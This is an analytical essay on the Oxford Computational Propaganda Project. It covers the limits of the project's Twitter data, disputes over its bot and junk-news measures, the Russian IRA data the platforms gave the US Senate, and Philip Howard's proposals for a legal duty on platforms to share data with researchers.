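# The Oxford Computational Propaganda Project and the campaign for researcher access to social media data

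## The Oxford project and the Twitter data it depended on

The Computational Propaganda Project was a research group at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford. It studied political manipulation on social media, especially "computational propaganda", its members' term for the use of automation, algorithms and large data sets to manipulate public opinion. Philip Howard, a professor of sociology who also became the institute's director, led the group, which was later renamed the Programme on Democracy and Technology. From 2017 its members argued, in newspapers and then before the US Senate, that Facebook, Twitter and Google should give independent researchers far more data. Their own studies had relied mostly on data that Twitter provided for free, and much of what they asked for stemmed from the faults of that data.

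According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *FAQs*, the project began in 2014 and spent its first two years largely on methods. Public science agencies paid for most of it. From 2014 to 2016, the US National Science Foundation funded work on bots, which are accounts run by software. The European Research Council funded a study of bots and political debate in Europe from 2015 to 2020. The Ford and Hewlett foundations later supported the project's American research.

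The project published much of its election work as "data memos", papers of a few pages on a current event. It asked colleagues for informal comments before publishing them, but the memos were not peer-reviewed. Some later fed into peer-reviewed journal articles.

### Making a data memo

An application programming interface, or API, lets outside software send requests to a company's servers. A researcher can write a program that requests, for example, every new tweet with a certain hashtag. The servers return each tweet's text, time, account name and a few other fields, within limits the company sets. Twitter ran several APIs, and the project mostly used the Streaming API, which was free and delivered public tweets in near real time.

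*Junk News and Bots during the French Presidential Election* (Howard, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2017) shows how the method worked. The team chose 32 hashtags with the help of country experts and a pilot collection. The printed list misspells the candidate François Fillon's name in #Fillion and #fillion2017, but a table note spells it correctly, so it is unclear which version the software tracked. From 13 to 19 March 2017, the Streaming API returned 842,146 tweets with the chosen hashtags. The team drew a random 10% sample of the 88,755 links in those tweets, and French-speaking coders spent two days sorting the linked sources into types such as professional news, parties and government, and other political content. The memo appeared on 22 April, the day before the first round of voting.

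One of those types was junk news. In the 2017 memos this was a loose description covering propaganda and extreme, hyper-partisan or conspiratorial material. By February 2018 the project had turned it into a rule, under which a source counts as junk if it meets at least three of five criteria:

- it ignores professional standards, for instance by hiding its authors or never correcting errors;
- its style is emotional and misleading;
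- it relies on false information or conspiracy theories;
- it is heavily biased;
- it imitates the look of real news outlets.

Coders judged the whole source, so every link to a junk site counted as junk whatever the particular story said.

The last step was to count the accounts that posted most often. The French memo called them "highly automated accounts" and attributed 7.2% of the traffic to them. The project later used the term "amplifier account" for an account that posted 50 or more times a day on one of the tracked hashtags.

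The memos' best-known kind of result was a ratio of professional news to poorer material. An earlier memo, Howard, Bolsover and colleagues (2017), in *Junk News and Bots during the U.S. Election*, took 138,686 tweets from users who gave a Michigan location and reported a ratio of about 1 to 1 for the days around the 2016 presidential vote. The French memo reported 2 to 1 for France and 4 to 1 for Germany. These figures are not comparable as they stand. The Michigan ratio sets professional news against junk alone, while the other two set it against all "other political" sources, a group that also includes citizens' blogs, humour and religious sites. The memos' own counts allow a fairer comparison:

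| Sample | Professional news links | Junk news links | All "other political" links | Professional to junk | Professional to all other political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, November 2016 | 6,408 | 6,469 | 11,868 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| France, March 2017 | 4,098 | 366 | 1,718 | 11 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Germany, early 2017 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 4 to 1 |

By either measure, the gap between Michigan and France is wider than in the headline figures. However, another weakness of the French sample is that the team selected tweets by hashtag alone. People in any country could use #Macron, so the tweets did not necessarily come from the "French voters" the memo refers to.

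### The cap and what it does to a result

The project acknowledged several limits of its data. The Streaming API had a cap, and Twitter documented its sampling poorly. The stream captured tweets that Twitter or their authors later removed, but only Twitter knew how many had been removed and why, and conversations were missing some of their parts. The project also bought data from Gnip, Twitter's in-house data broker, and listed it among the sources with their own limits, but did not specify which limits applied to which source.

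According to the memos, Twitter's Streaming API returned at most 1% of all public tweets at any given time. A query should have returned every matching tweet unless the matches exceeded that limit, in which case Twitter returned a sample and did not publish how it chose the tweets. *Sourcing and Automation of Political News and Information over Social Media* (Bradshaw, Howard and colleagues, 2019), the project's main journal article on the subject, instead describes the cap as around 1% of the tweets related to a given query. That would mean losing about 99% of every collection, which published tests contradict.

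A cap on the number of tweets the API delivers can bias a data set as well as shrink it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cap is 60 tweets a second. For ten quiet hours, people post 20 tweets a second on the tracked hashtags, and 10% of them link to junk. For the next two hours, they post 150 a second, and 30% link to junk. The API delivers all 720,000 tweets from the quiet hours, 72,000 of them junk. The busy hours produce 1,080,000 tweets, 324,000 of them junk, but the API delivers only 432,000, of which 129,600 are junk. The true junk share over the twelve hours is 22% (396,000 of 1,800,000), but the captured share is 17.5% (201,600 of 1,152,000). The captured share is too low because the busy hours are underrepresented, even though the sample from each hour has the correct share of junk.

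*Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared the results of the same query about Syria on the free Streaming API and on the Firehose, the expensive feed of every public tweet. Over four weeks the Streaming API returned 528,592 tweets and the Firehose 1,280,344, so the free stream caught about 41%. Its coverage fell when the volume of matching tweets spiked, as in the invented case. Random samples of the same size from the Firehose identified the top hashtags well, but the Streaming API did not do so consistently, and on some days its ranking was negatively correlated with the true one.

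In a follow-up paper, *When is it Biased?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014) traced the errors to particular hours. For one film hashtag, the stream under-represented a morning spike and over-represented later ones. The researchers argued that queries that stayed below the cap would generally be unbiased.

When a query hit the cap, Twitter's Streaming API sent a message with a running total of undelivered tweets. *Variation across Scales* (Wu, Rizoiu and Xie, 2020) checked those totals by splitting one large query among eight collecting programs, which together collected almost all the tweets. A single program collected 53% of them, and the share ranged from 41% to 78% depending on the hour. The totals matched the number of missing tweets with a median error below 0.05%. With such a count, a researcher in the invented example could scale the busy hours back up and recover the 22%.

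However, in data from January 2017, close in time to the Oxford memos, Wu and colleagues found that Twitter was running four counters in parallel. Anyone who treated them as a single counter would find only about a quarter of the missing tweets. In the invented example, that mistake would raise the estimate from 17.5% to about 19%, still below the true figure. The messages also gave only the number of missing tweets, not their content.

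The cap probably didn't affect the French memo, whose collection averaged 1.4 tweets a second. Twitter's limit was 50 a second in March 2020, and 1% of the 500 million daily tweets that Morstatter and colleagues reported in 2014 is about 58 a second. Even an hour twenty times busier than average would have stayed below both figures. The Michigan tweets came from a national collection of some 22 million over eleven days, about 23 a second on average, and election night could well have exceeded the limit. Neither memo reports how many tweets were withheld. The cap was also the only limit that researchers could get around themselves, by splitting their queries as Wu and colleagues did. Only Twitter had records of removed tweets and the reasons for their removal.

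### Objections to the findings

In June 2017 Twitter called outside research on bots "often inaccurate and methodologically flawed". It acknowledged that its public API left out the signals it used to detect manipulation, because manipulators could learn from them. That September the Oxford group published a study of more than 7 million tweets, which suggested that polarizing and false news had been especially common in battleground states. Twitter, which had seen the study in advance, then said that such research through its "search API" was "almost always" flawed, according to BuzzFeed News' *Researchers Are Upset That Twitter Is Dismissing Their Work*. The project says it mostly used the Streaming API instead. BuzzFeed News did agree with Twitter that the study had not been peer reviewed.

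Twitter made a more detailed case in September 2017. It wrote that outsiders could not see its enforcement, because it often acted shortly after the stream had delivered a tweet. It added that filters, active for more than 97% of users, hid low-quality posts from view. A researcher's data set could therefore include a link that hardly anyone had seen. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told BuzzFeed News in response that bot studies measure engagement, such as retweets, which already reflects the filters. That is a fair defence of studies that weigh engagement, but a weaker one of the Oxford ratios, which count each tweeted link once regardless of how many people saw it.

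Twitter was still making the complaint three years later. Its *Bot or not* (2020) criticized commercial services that used the company's free data to count bots, and said their research "often does not hold up to scrutiny". It also defined a bot as an automated account, "nothing more or less".

Academic critics Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) went further. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, they argue that studies of political bots rely either on crude rules of thumb or, far more often, on Botometer, an automatic bot detection tool. They inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had classified as bots using Botometer, and could not find a single bot among them. Their inspection did not test the 50-a-day rule, which does not use Botometer, but the rule looks like the kind they distrust, since a human activist can also post 50 times in a day.

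The project replied that its rule is simple but no worse than the alternatives. Bradshaw and colleagues write that machine-learning methods yield similar numbers, and that they found very few human users who averaged more than 49.5 tweets a day on the tracked hashtags. They count very active humans as amplifiers, and concede that they cannot say who was behind the accounts. According to the project's FAQs, the rule misses amplifiers that post less often.

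The weak part of this reply is the claim that few humans post so much, because establishing it requires telling humans from programs, which the critics doubt anyone outside Twitter can do. The article reports one check by hand, on tweets about the January 2018 State of the Union address, in which the team judged most of the accounts over the threshold to be spam bots. But only 15 accounts were over the threshold, compared with 4,165 in the 2016 election sample.

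Better data would settle some of these questions. Twitter's detection signals could show how many of those 4,165 accounts were automated. Its enforcement records could show which tweets it removed and how quickly, and view counts would resolve the point about filters. Complete data would also help researchers apply the threshold accurately. If the stream drops four tweets in ten, an account that posts 60 times a day appears to post about 36 times and isn't counted.

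More data cannot settle what should count as junk news. The project's coders agreed closely, scoring 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. That shows they applied the criteria consistently, but it doesn't answer a critic who thinks the criteria catch too many partisan sites. The choice of categories also affects the results considerably. The 2019 article repeats the 1 to 1 ratio for the 2016 election, now with national data, but it reaches that ratio by counting WikiLeaks and Russian sources together with junk news. With junk news alone, professional news leads by about 1.3 to 1. Twitter's records also could not show whether a human who posts 50 times a day is a propagandist or an enthusiast. "Amplifier" covers both, so a reader who takes it to mean "bot" will overstate what the project found.

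### Why Twitter could not stand in for Facebook

Twitter's public API helped "a relatively small company" become the most studied social network, according to *Accountable Social Platforms*. A question that Twitter (2018) answered for the US Senate gave 48 million as 15% of its accounts, which implies a total of about 320 million. Facebook had more than 2 billion monthly users at the time, and 48% of Americans in a 2017 survey used it for news, according to another of the project's memos, *Polarization, Partisanship and Junk News Consumption over Social Media in the US* (Narayanan, Kollanyi and colleagues, 2018).

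In *Computational Propaganda and Political Big Data* (2017), Bolsover and Howard observed that most technical studies used Twitter because it was more open than Facebook, which was more widely used. They urged researchers to decide what data they needed to answer a question before trying to get it. They also noted that Twitter's data included almost no information about users' education, religion or politics, so even a complete set of tweets would not show what kinds of people were sharing what.

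A larger sample of tweets cannot fix this, because the two sites had different users and much of what people shared on Facebook went to friends or closed groups, where no outside program could follow it. Narayanan and colleagues studied both platforms over the same three months, but their Facebook data came from 10,691 public pages. The average Twitter group in their study had shared 54% of the junk sources on their list, and the average Facebook group 33%. They could not tell from the public data whether this gap reflected a real difference between the platforms or only the part of Facebook they could see.

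## The demand for data on Russian interference, 2017 and 2018

In April 2017 Facebook published a report on "information operations", its first public acknowledgement that political actors had been using the site to influence opinion. The report estimated that content from the accounts involved accounted for less than a tenth of a percent of the total reach of civic content, in a passage reproduced in emptywheel's *Facebook's Global Data*. Facebook did not say who was responsible, but said its data did not contradict the US intelligence agencies, which had blamed Russia.

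Howard and Robert Gorwa, a researcher on the Oxford project, replied in The Washington Post. The project's notice of the article, *Facebook could tell us how Russia interfered in our elections* (DemTech, 2017), is dated 22 May, and Newsday reprinted the article. Howard and Gorwa argued that Facebook could use its metadata (records about accounts rather than the posts themselves) to identify which accounts had spread fake news, where they operated and what they did during the election. Because Facebook would not share this metadata, outsiders could not tell how many voters the accounts had reached or where the interference came from. Howard and Gorwa wanted the House Intelligence Committee to call Facebook to testify.

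Howard and Gorwa responded to Facebook's figure by arguing that even a small share of activity could matter if it was concentrated. In an invented example, fake accounts produce 0.1% of the reach of all civic content in a year, and genuine content reaches people evenly across states and months. If all the fake content goes to states with a tenth of the audience, it makes up about 1% of what people there see. If it also appears within a tenth of the year, its share there in those weeks is about 9%. The national average for the year is still 0.1%. Howard and Gorwa therefore asked whether the activity had been mostly in swing states, whether it had started during the Republican primaries, and whether it had peaked in the last three days before the vote.

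They were less careful with their own figures. They wrote that people interested in French politics had posted one "fake news" story for every two by professional journalists. That 2 to 1 ratio came from the French memo, which compared professional news with a group that included blogs and humour as well as junk.

Helen Margetts, then the institute's director, made a similar complaint that spring in *Nature Human Behaviour*. She was writing about ordinary political behaviour rather than Russia, in particular how people respond to seeing what others like, share and support. According to the University of Oxford's *A 'stranglehold' on the data that could help explain political extremism*, she pointed out that about 128 million Americans had produced 8.8 billion likes, posts, comments and shares about the 2016 election on Facebook, and that researchers could not get the data they needed to study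 such behaviour.

Margetts also thought a media outcry had discouraged Facebook from publishing results or working with academics. The outcry was over "manipulation of emotions", after an experiment increased the proportion of sad items in users' news feeds. She found the accusation strange, since the company constantly ran tests on its users to increase usage and revenue. If she was right, a company that shared its research took a risk that a more secretive company avoided, and appeals to goodwill were unlikely to change that.

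### From sample ads to network data

According to The Nation, a Facebook official told Time magazine in spring 2017 that the company had no evidence of Russian agents buying ads. On 6 September, its chief security officer, Alex Stamos, disclosed that it had found such ads. The buyer was the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company that ran fake American accounts and pages before and after the 2016 election. Facebook gave Congress about 3,000 of the ads and said they had reached 10 million users.

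In October Howard and Bence Kollanyi, another member of the project, responded in a second Washington Post article. Gorwa (2017) posted its opening on the institute's website on 5 October under the title *Facebook has so much more to tell us*. Howard and Kollanyi welcomed the release of the ads but called it "only the first small step". They wanted the companies to share network data as well, because people on these sites mostly communicate with networks of family and friends. Ads show what the IRA said, but to find out how its messages spread, researchers need to know which accounts passed them on and to whom.

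That month Jonathan Albright, a researcher at Columbia University, found that content from just six of the roughly 470 known IRA pages and accounts had been shared about 340 million times, Columbia Journalism Review reported. He concluded that the main push had not necessarily come through advertising. Albright was right to look beyond advertising, since most of the IRA's material consisted of organic posts, which nobody paid Facebook to promote. But his figure is hard to reconcile with the data Facebook later gave the Senate, which showed 31 million shares across 81 pages, less than a tenth of his figure for six. He was either measuring something different or relying on a badly inflated count, and nobody outside Facebook could tell which without the company's data.

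Some observers thought the criticism of the companies had gone too far. In *Bashing Facebook Is Not the Answer to Curbing Russian Influence Operations*, Collier and Kaminska objected to journalists casting social media firms as the "pantomime villain". Monica Kaminska had worked on the Oxford project. Senator Marco Rubio later compared blaming the platforms to blaming the builders of a road because an enemy had driven tanks along it. This is a reasonable point about blame, but it does not answer the request for data, because Facebook could be innocent of the whole operation and still be the only one with a record of it.

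### Howard's testimony in August 2018

Howard appeared before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 1 August 2018. In his written statement, *Foreign Influence on Social Media Platforms* (2018), he said it was difficult to know how many Americans had seen the Russian messages or how many voters the messages had influenced, and that only the companies could share that data or estimate the numbers accurately. At the hearing, Senator Dianne Feinstein asked whether he could estimate how many Americans Russian-linked activity had reached. He answered, "No. That is very difficult to do" (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing on Foreign Influence Operations' Use of Social Media Platforms*, 2018). He also told her that outsiders were "juggling probabilities and percentages" to guess which accounts were Russian, though an account occasionally gave itself away by lapsing into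 Cyrillic.

He proposed in writing "a regular flow of data about public life" to election administrators, researchers and civil society groups, in place of the small amounts that companies released from time to time. The day before the hearing, Facebook had announced the removal of 32 suspicious pages and accounts and published examples of their images. Several senators praised it, but Facebook had still chosen what to disclose and when.

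Howard ended his opening remarks by saying that the time for industry self-regulation had "probably passed". When Senator Jack Reed asked him to elaborate, he said he mostly meant that more open data would help people catch manipulation faster, though the original remark sounds like a call for broad regulation. He added that much of the evidence had come out very slowly over two years, often after prodding from Congress. Route Fifty's *The Government Needs Better Data to Stop Election Meddling* combined the two remarks into one quotation, with the self-regulation line at the end, so readers could not see that he had explained it. Howard later gave senators a more detailed written list of reforms.

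Another witness, John Kelly, the head of the network analysis firm Graphika, agreed that detecting these campaigns required data from all the platforms, but was more cautious about who should see it. Because of concerns about privacy and free speech, he suggested letting an industry consortium have "the first crack" at detection. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, came closer to Howard's position. He asked at the end whether Congress could "urge, force, nudge" the platforms to share more anonymised data with independent researchers.

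### Was it "safe to assume" an influence?

Howard wrote that only the companies could estimate the influence of the Russian messages, then immediately added that it was "safe to assume" they had one, "in different ways, in different states". He had good grounds for saying that the platforms had delivered the messages, but his evidence did not show that the campaign mattered. His statement cited experiments in which social media posts or search results affected people's voting or stated preferences. Those experiments show that such influence is possible, but not that the IRA achieved it. His claim is also worded so loosely that a single changed vote would make it true.

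The best later test covers only Twitter. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues used a survey of nearly 1,500 Americans who had agreed to let researchers link their answers to their Twitter accounts. The polling company YouGov questioned them in April 2016, October 2016 and just after the election, according to *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (2023). The researchers could therefore compare people's exposure to IRA accounts with changes in their views and with their votes. Exposure was largely limited to strongly partisan Republicans. Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 US election* (2023) reports no measurable changes in attitudes, polarization or voting behaviour among those exposed.

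This counts against Howard's assumption, at least for Twitter. It doesn't rule out an effect too small for a survey of this size to detect, and it doesn't cover Facebook or Instagram. The researchers add that the campaign may have had other consequences. Their method also shows that researchers can study exposure without a company's full records if users agree to take part, although this team still needed to know which accounts belonged to the IRA.

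### What the companies gave the Senate

The Senate committee had obtained data on IRA accounts from Facebook, Twitter and Google and passed it to outside teams for analysis. One team consisted of Oxford researchers and Graphika staff. Their report, *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018* (Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, 2018), came out in December. It is the best test in this period of what researchers could do with company data.

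| | Facebook and Instagram | Twitter | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | 3,393, from 76 ad accounts | n/a | Images of 655 |
| Organic material | 67,502 Facebook posts from 81 pages; 116,205 Instagram posts from 133 accounts | 8,489,989 tweets from 3,822 accounts | 228 YouTube videos |
| Years covered | 2015–2017 | 2009–2018 | 2014–2018 |
| Main gaps | No groups or personal profiles; English only | Only accounts Twitter had identified | No account data or context; tables not machine-readable |

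The totals do not show that the IRA was more active on Twitter than on Facebook, because at least 57% of the tweets were in Russian, while Facebook supplied data only on English-language activity. Howard and colleagues write that Facebook also left out IRA groups and profiles it had found in its own investigation.

Google provided the least useful data. It sent the ads as images, the videos without metadata, and its tables as PDF files that software could not read. The researchers concluded that Google must have had the original spreadsheets and had chosen to convert them. They could not reconstruct the IRA's activity on YouTube from these files, so they counted links to YouTube in the IRA's tweets, which they admit is an imperfect substitute. The House Intelligence Committee had caused a similar problem by publishing 3,517 Facebook and Instagram ads as PDFs. The team could analyse only 3,233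 of them, largely because of errors in extracting the text.

The companies must have supplied the data in stages, though it is not entirely clear when they handed everything over. The report gives the summer of 2017, and Howard's testimony also mentions small amounts of data released "last summer". But Facebook did not disclose the ads publicly until September 2017, and the report's appendices list tweets dated as late as 31 May 2018, so some of Twitter's data must have arrived at least nine months after that summer.

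The researchers worked under a non-disclosure agreement with the committee. They say it lasted "a short period of 7 months" while they prepared the report. If it ended with publication in December, it was already in force when Howard testified in August. The arrangement gave one selected team detailed data for a limited time, far short of the regular flow Howard had asked for. Other researchers could read the team's tables but could not get the underlying files from the team to check them.

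### What the data showed

Ads were a small part of the operation. The IRA published 183,707 organic posts on Facebook and Instagram, about 54 for every ad. Users shared the Facebook posts 31 million times and liked them 39 million times, and the Instagram posts received almost 185 million likes. The 2,855 ads that the team could assign to a single audience received 3.1 million clicks and cost about $74,000.

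Organic posts drew more total engagement than ads mainly because there were more of them. The Facebook posts averaged about 1,165 likes, shares, comments and emoji reactions each, and the ads about 1,099 clicks each, though the comparison is rough because clicks and likes are different things. Some of the organic response also resulted from advertising, since the ads led people to IRA pages where they saw the organic posts. Even so, anyone who looked only at the ads would have missed most of what the IRA published.

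Twitter's account metadata proved as valuable as Howard and Gorwa had predicted Facebook's would be. It included the IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) from which people had run the accounts. The researchers found that accounts posing as liberals and accounts posing as conservatives had used the same addresses, which they could not have established from the text of the tweets.

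The data also let the team answer some of the questions from the May 2017 article. Activity did not peak in the last three days before the vote. The busiest day for ads was the day after the first presidential debate in September 2016, and the busiest month was April 2017. Organic posts peaked in December 2016 on Facebook and in May 2017 on Instagram. More than half of the Facebook shares, 16.7 million of 31 million, came in 2017, after the election. Three of the five most-liked Facebook posts had no direct political content.

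The findings on swing states contradict what Howard had told the Senate. When Feinstein asked how far IRA activity had reached real Americans, he said that it was significant and "concentrated in swing states". In his written statement, he made the swing-state claim about misinformation on Twitter in general, not about the IRA. In the December report, he and his co-authors found that the IRA had rarely targeted its ads by location. Of the 1,673 instances in which it did, 543 were in swing states, or about 32%. The 16 states that the team counted as swing states had about 37% of the US population, so the ads show no concentration there. The researchers believed that the targeting had more to do with race, as in the ads aimed at African Americans in Ferguson and Baltimore. The data did not show where the people who saw the organic posts lived, so the comparison covers only ads.

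### What was still missing

The data do not support the claim in the December report's summary that "over 30 million users" shared IRA posts. Facebook supplied the number of shares, so a person who shared ten posts added ten to the total. The researchers acknowledge a few pages later that they could not tell how much of the activity came from unique users. The number of people who shared posts could be far below 30 million, and the figure also leaves out everyone who saw a post without reacting to it. Facebook had estimated that IRA material reached 126 million people on its main site, but the researchers could not check that estimate with their data.

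The data also covered only the accounts that the companies had already caught, so it couldn't show how many they had missed. Kelly told senators that the IRA was involved in a minority of the disinformation campaigns his firm had examined, and that nobody knew how much of the IRA's own work the known accounts represented. His firm had found that about 28% of a sample of the closed accounts were connected to at least one account still active on another platform.

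Howard and colleagues recommended that every platform provide "an open and consistent API" for researchers. They complained that Facebook was promoting the transparency of ads while closing its interface for public posts, and that it offered no interface for Instagram. They wrote that Twitter had withdrawn some access and explained little about how it sampled the data it still provided. Their findings support the recommendation, because the IRA's pages were public and most of its activity consisted of unpaid posts rather than ads. With a good API, researchers could have studied the posts as they appeared and perhaps found accounts that the companies had missed.

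An API for public posts would not have filled the other gaps, though. It would not normally include IP addresses or private groups, and it could not show how many people had seen a post or how they later voted. The Senate data posed few privacy problems because, as the researchers note, it covered only fake accounts. To measure the IRA's reach and influence, the researchers would have needed data about the real people who saw its posts, which the companies would have had much stronger reasons to withhold.

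## Howard's proposals for a legal duty to share data

In July 2018, two weeks before he testified to the Senate, Howard argued in Foreign Policy magazine that the law should make companies share their data. His institute reposted the article, *Our Data, Ourselves* (Howard, 2018), as *Phil Howard on democratizing data* (2018). At the hearing, Senator Angus King asked each witness for written recommendations. Howard replied on 4 September in *Questions for the Record* (2018), reusing much of the article's text.

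Howard wrote that democracies have long relied on institutions that carefully collect information about public life. A handful of technology companies now gather far more of it than anyone else and use it for profit. Howard thought governments could respond by regulating either content or how and when companies profit from information about people, and he thought the second option was far better. In his view, regulating content would create "massive new censorship mechanisms", whether governments reviewed posts themselves or told companies how to do it.

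This is a better argument against the first option than for the second. Sharing data does not remove posts, so a government that adopted all of Howard's reforms would still have to decide what to do about the propaganda researchers found.

### The five reforms

| Reform | What companies would have to do | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary reports | Tell users, on request, which advertisers, data miners and political consultants have used their data | The user |
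| Data donation | Help users pass their data to groups they want to support | Civic groups, political parties, medical researchers |
| 10% share | Hand over 10% of all user data and reserve 10% of ads for public service announcements | Public health researchers, civic groups, professional journalists, educators, public science agencies |
| Wider non-profit rule | Stop profiting from the sale of more kinds of socially valuable data | Public agencies, and through them the public |
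| Public audits | Submit algorithms to regular checks, explain them to users and archive all ads | Public auditors and investigators, users |

The donation list includes political parties, but neither list of recipients includes researchers who study elections, such as Howard's own group, unless they count as educators or get the data through a science agency.

The beneficiary reports would also cover later sales of the data. If a data-mining firm combined people's records and sold them to a party, those people could still find out that the party had them. But a platform can report only those it dealt with directly, so the law would have to make every later buyer report as well. In his answers to senators, Howard added that users should see who had paid for the ads aimed at them. He suggested starting with political material, because a record of everything would be huge.

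The non-profit rule would extend one that exists in many US states, where data-mining firms cannot profit from selling voter registration data. The article proposed covering data on places of employment too, while the Senate version referred to the kinds of data that the US census collects. Howard wanted agencies to receive such data and add to what is in the public domain, but he did not say whether they would publish totals or individual records. A public list of who works where would be much more intrusive than the totals a census office publishes.

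Howard supported the audits by pointing out that public agencies already check gambling machines and trading algorithms without violating intellectual property. This answers the companies' claim that their algorithms are secret. But it doesn't settle what auditors should look for, because there is no agreed standard for a good news feed, whereas a gambling machine has odds that an inspector can test.

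Howard thought his proposals would need few new laws, since competition regulators in the EU and the United States "may already have the authority" to set mandatory rules. He did not say which powers he meant. He also compared the platforms to the post office and broadcasters, which governments have long regulated. The comparison supports regulation in general but not a duty to share data with researchers, since nobody expects the post office to give them mail.

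### Which tenth?

The 10% share is the most ambitious and least defined of the reforms. Howard did not say which 10% of "all user data" he meant, and the selection would determine what researchers could do with the data.

If Facebook had shared all its data on a random tenth of its users in 2018, the sample would have covered more than 200 million people. That is far more than researchers need to estimate an average, since a random sample of 10,000 users is enough to estimate the share who saw a certain story to within about one percentage point. But the larger sample would still have been too small to provide the network data that Howard and Kollanyi had asked for in 2017. It would have included both people in only about 1% of friendships, so researchers could rarely have followed a message from one user to the next.

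A random tenth of all posts would also make it harder to tell which accounts meet the project's threshold of 50 posts a day. An account that posts 60 times a day would have about six posts in the sample. Researchers could multiply by ten, but on any given day about 27% of such accounts would fall below the threshold by chance. If companies picked the tenth themselves, they could pick the least useful posts, much as Google gave the Senate tables that software could not read.

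Howard also left open whether users would have to consent. Requiring consent would make the 10% share another form of data donation, but not requiring it would conflict with his aim of letting citizens decide what to do with their data. The advertising share is just as vague, because 10% of ads could be measured by number, views or value.

### The privacy objection

The companies' main objection to sharing data is privacy, and the Cambridge Analytica case is a powerful example of the risk. In 2014 a Cambridge University researcher, acting in a private capacity, put a psychological questionnaire on Facebook. People who took it agreed to hand over data about themselves and their friends, who had not consented. The researcher passed on data about at least 50 million users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

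A researcher collected the data through a channel Facebook provided, then gave them to someone else. Howard's 10% share would let many more recipients do the same, including small civic groups with little experience of guarding personal records. Removing names would not be enough, because a detailed history of someone's contacts and reading can identify them. Nobody can recall a file once others have copied it. The company would also risk paying for a recipient's misconduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case that followed the scandal.

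Howard answers that the data would flow "in a secured way". He did not explain what that meant in the article or in his reply to senators. Encryption protects data from theft, but the Cambridge researcher did not steal data in that sense, and a secure transfer does not control what the recipient later does with the data.

Howard gave part of a better answer to the privacy objection elsewhere in the article, where he noted that most democracies already have science agencies, libraries and privacy officials able to administer large public collections. Researchers already work with sensitive census, tax and health records under strict controls, for example in secure facilities. Treating social media data the same way would address much of the objection, although this approach suits university teams better than the journalists and civic groups on Howard's list.

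Howard wrote about public collections again in The Guardian on 15 August 2020. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media need a radical rebuild* (2020), he wrote that companies should contribute to "public archives such as libraries" and help citizens donate data to charities and causes. His book *Lie Machines*, published the same year, devotes the most space to how disinformation campaigns work, according to Diplomatic Courier's *A Modern Cautionary Tale*.

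Data donation can raise the same privacy problem as the Cambridge questionnaire, because users choose to take part but their friends do not. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* that donated archives can contain private conversations and information about people outside the study. One solution is to process the archive on the donor's own device. In *Assessing mobile instant messenger networks with donated data*, a Dutch study of WhatsApp, Corten, Boeschoten and colleagues (2025) used software that extracted only how many contacts and groups the donor had. This protects the friends, but it would not work for a study of propaganda, because researchers would need to know what the messages said.

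### Who donates

Howard presented donation mainly as a form of civic expression. Whether donors are typical is irrelevant to that purpose, but it matters a great deal if researchers want to use the data to describe all users.

Few people donate their data, even when researchers pay them. Corten and colleagues invited 4,800 members of a Dutch panel designed to represent the population. Of the 3,190 who could take part, 929 said they were willing and 492 donated something, or about 10% of those invited. The donors were younger and better educated than WhatsApp users in general. In a German study, *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, 12.8% of 2,318 eligible users donated in 2024. Rates for individual platforms ranged from 5.8% for TikTok to 8.2% for Instagram. About two-thirds of the donors did not donate again when asked in early 2025.

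Facebook caused some of the loss by changing the layout of its download files during the second round, which left the researchers' software unable to read an unknown number of the donations. A legal duty to facilitate donation could prevent this by requiring a stable format. It could also require longer histories, since Instagram's files covered only seven days of viewing.

Data donation also varies with people's politics. *Opting in but not Donating?*, a study of Google searches during the 2025 German election, found that Green voters were more willing to take part, and that both they and voters for the liberal FDP were more likely to finish. According to the University of Zurich's *UZH's Data Donation Lab supports data journalism cooperation project*, most of the 681 people who donated TikTok feeds for another project on that election said they had voted for the Greens or the Left.

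The best evidence in favour of donated data comes from a Dutch study that Ernesto de León presented in June 2026, as summarized in *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026). About 500 of 4,600 people donated their data, and they were older, better educated and less left-leaning than the rest. Yet the links between people's characteristics and their online behaviour were often similar among donors and in the full sample, although some changed direction. De León concluded that the method was more robust than researchers had assumed.

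His finding applies to relationships between variables, and estimates of how common something is are more easily biased by who donates. If 10% of users regularly see junk news, and 5% of those users donate their data compared with 10% of everyone else, then only about 5% of donors will be people who regularly see junk news, roughly half the true share. Researchers can correct for this if they know how much the donation rates differ, but the Dutch and German results differ on whether donors are older or younger than average, and on whether they are further left or right.

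Howard's version would probably produce a more skewed sample than these studies, because users would pick the groups they wanted to support, whereas researchers chose whom to invite to the studies. A party would mostly receive data from its own supporters. Such data could not answer Feinstein's question about how many Americans the Russian accounts had reached.

### An archive of every ad

Howard's 2018 list included an archive of all ads for public investigators to use. In The New York Times in March 2019, he proposed opening the archive to the public, having an independent council run it, and funding it with a small part of advertising revenue. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Way to Detect the Next Russian Misinformation Campaign* (2019) gives his main reason for including every ad. Research had found that the most polarizing Facebook ads came from political groups that had not registered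 with the Federal Election Commission, and that these groups produced four times as many ads as registered groups.

An archive limited to political ads depends on someone labelling them correctly. Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, in *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*, found weaknesses in Facebook's archive of US political ads that let malicious advertisers avoid accurate disclosure. Including every ad would remove the incentive to disguise political ads as non-political, but it would not stop buyers from giving false names, as the IRA did with its fake American pages.

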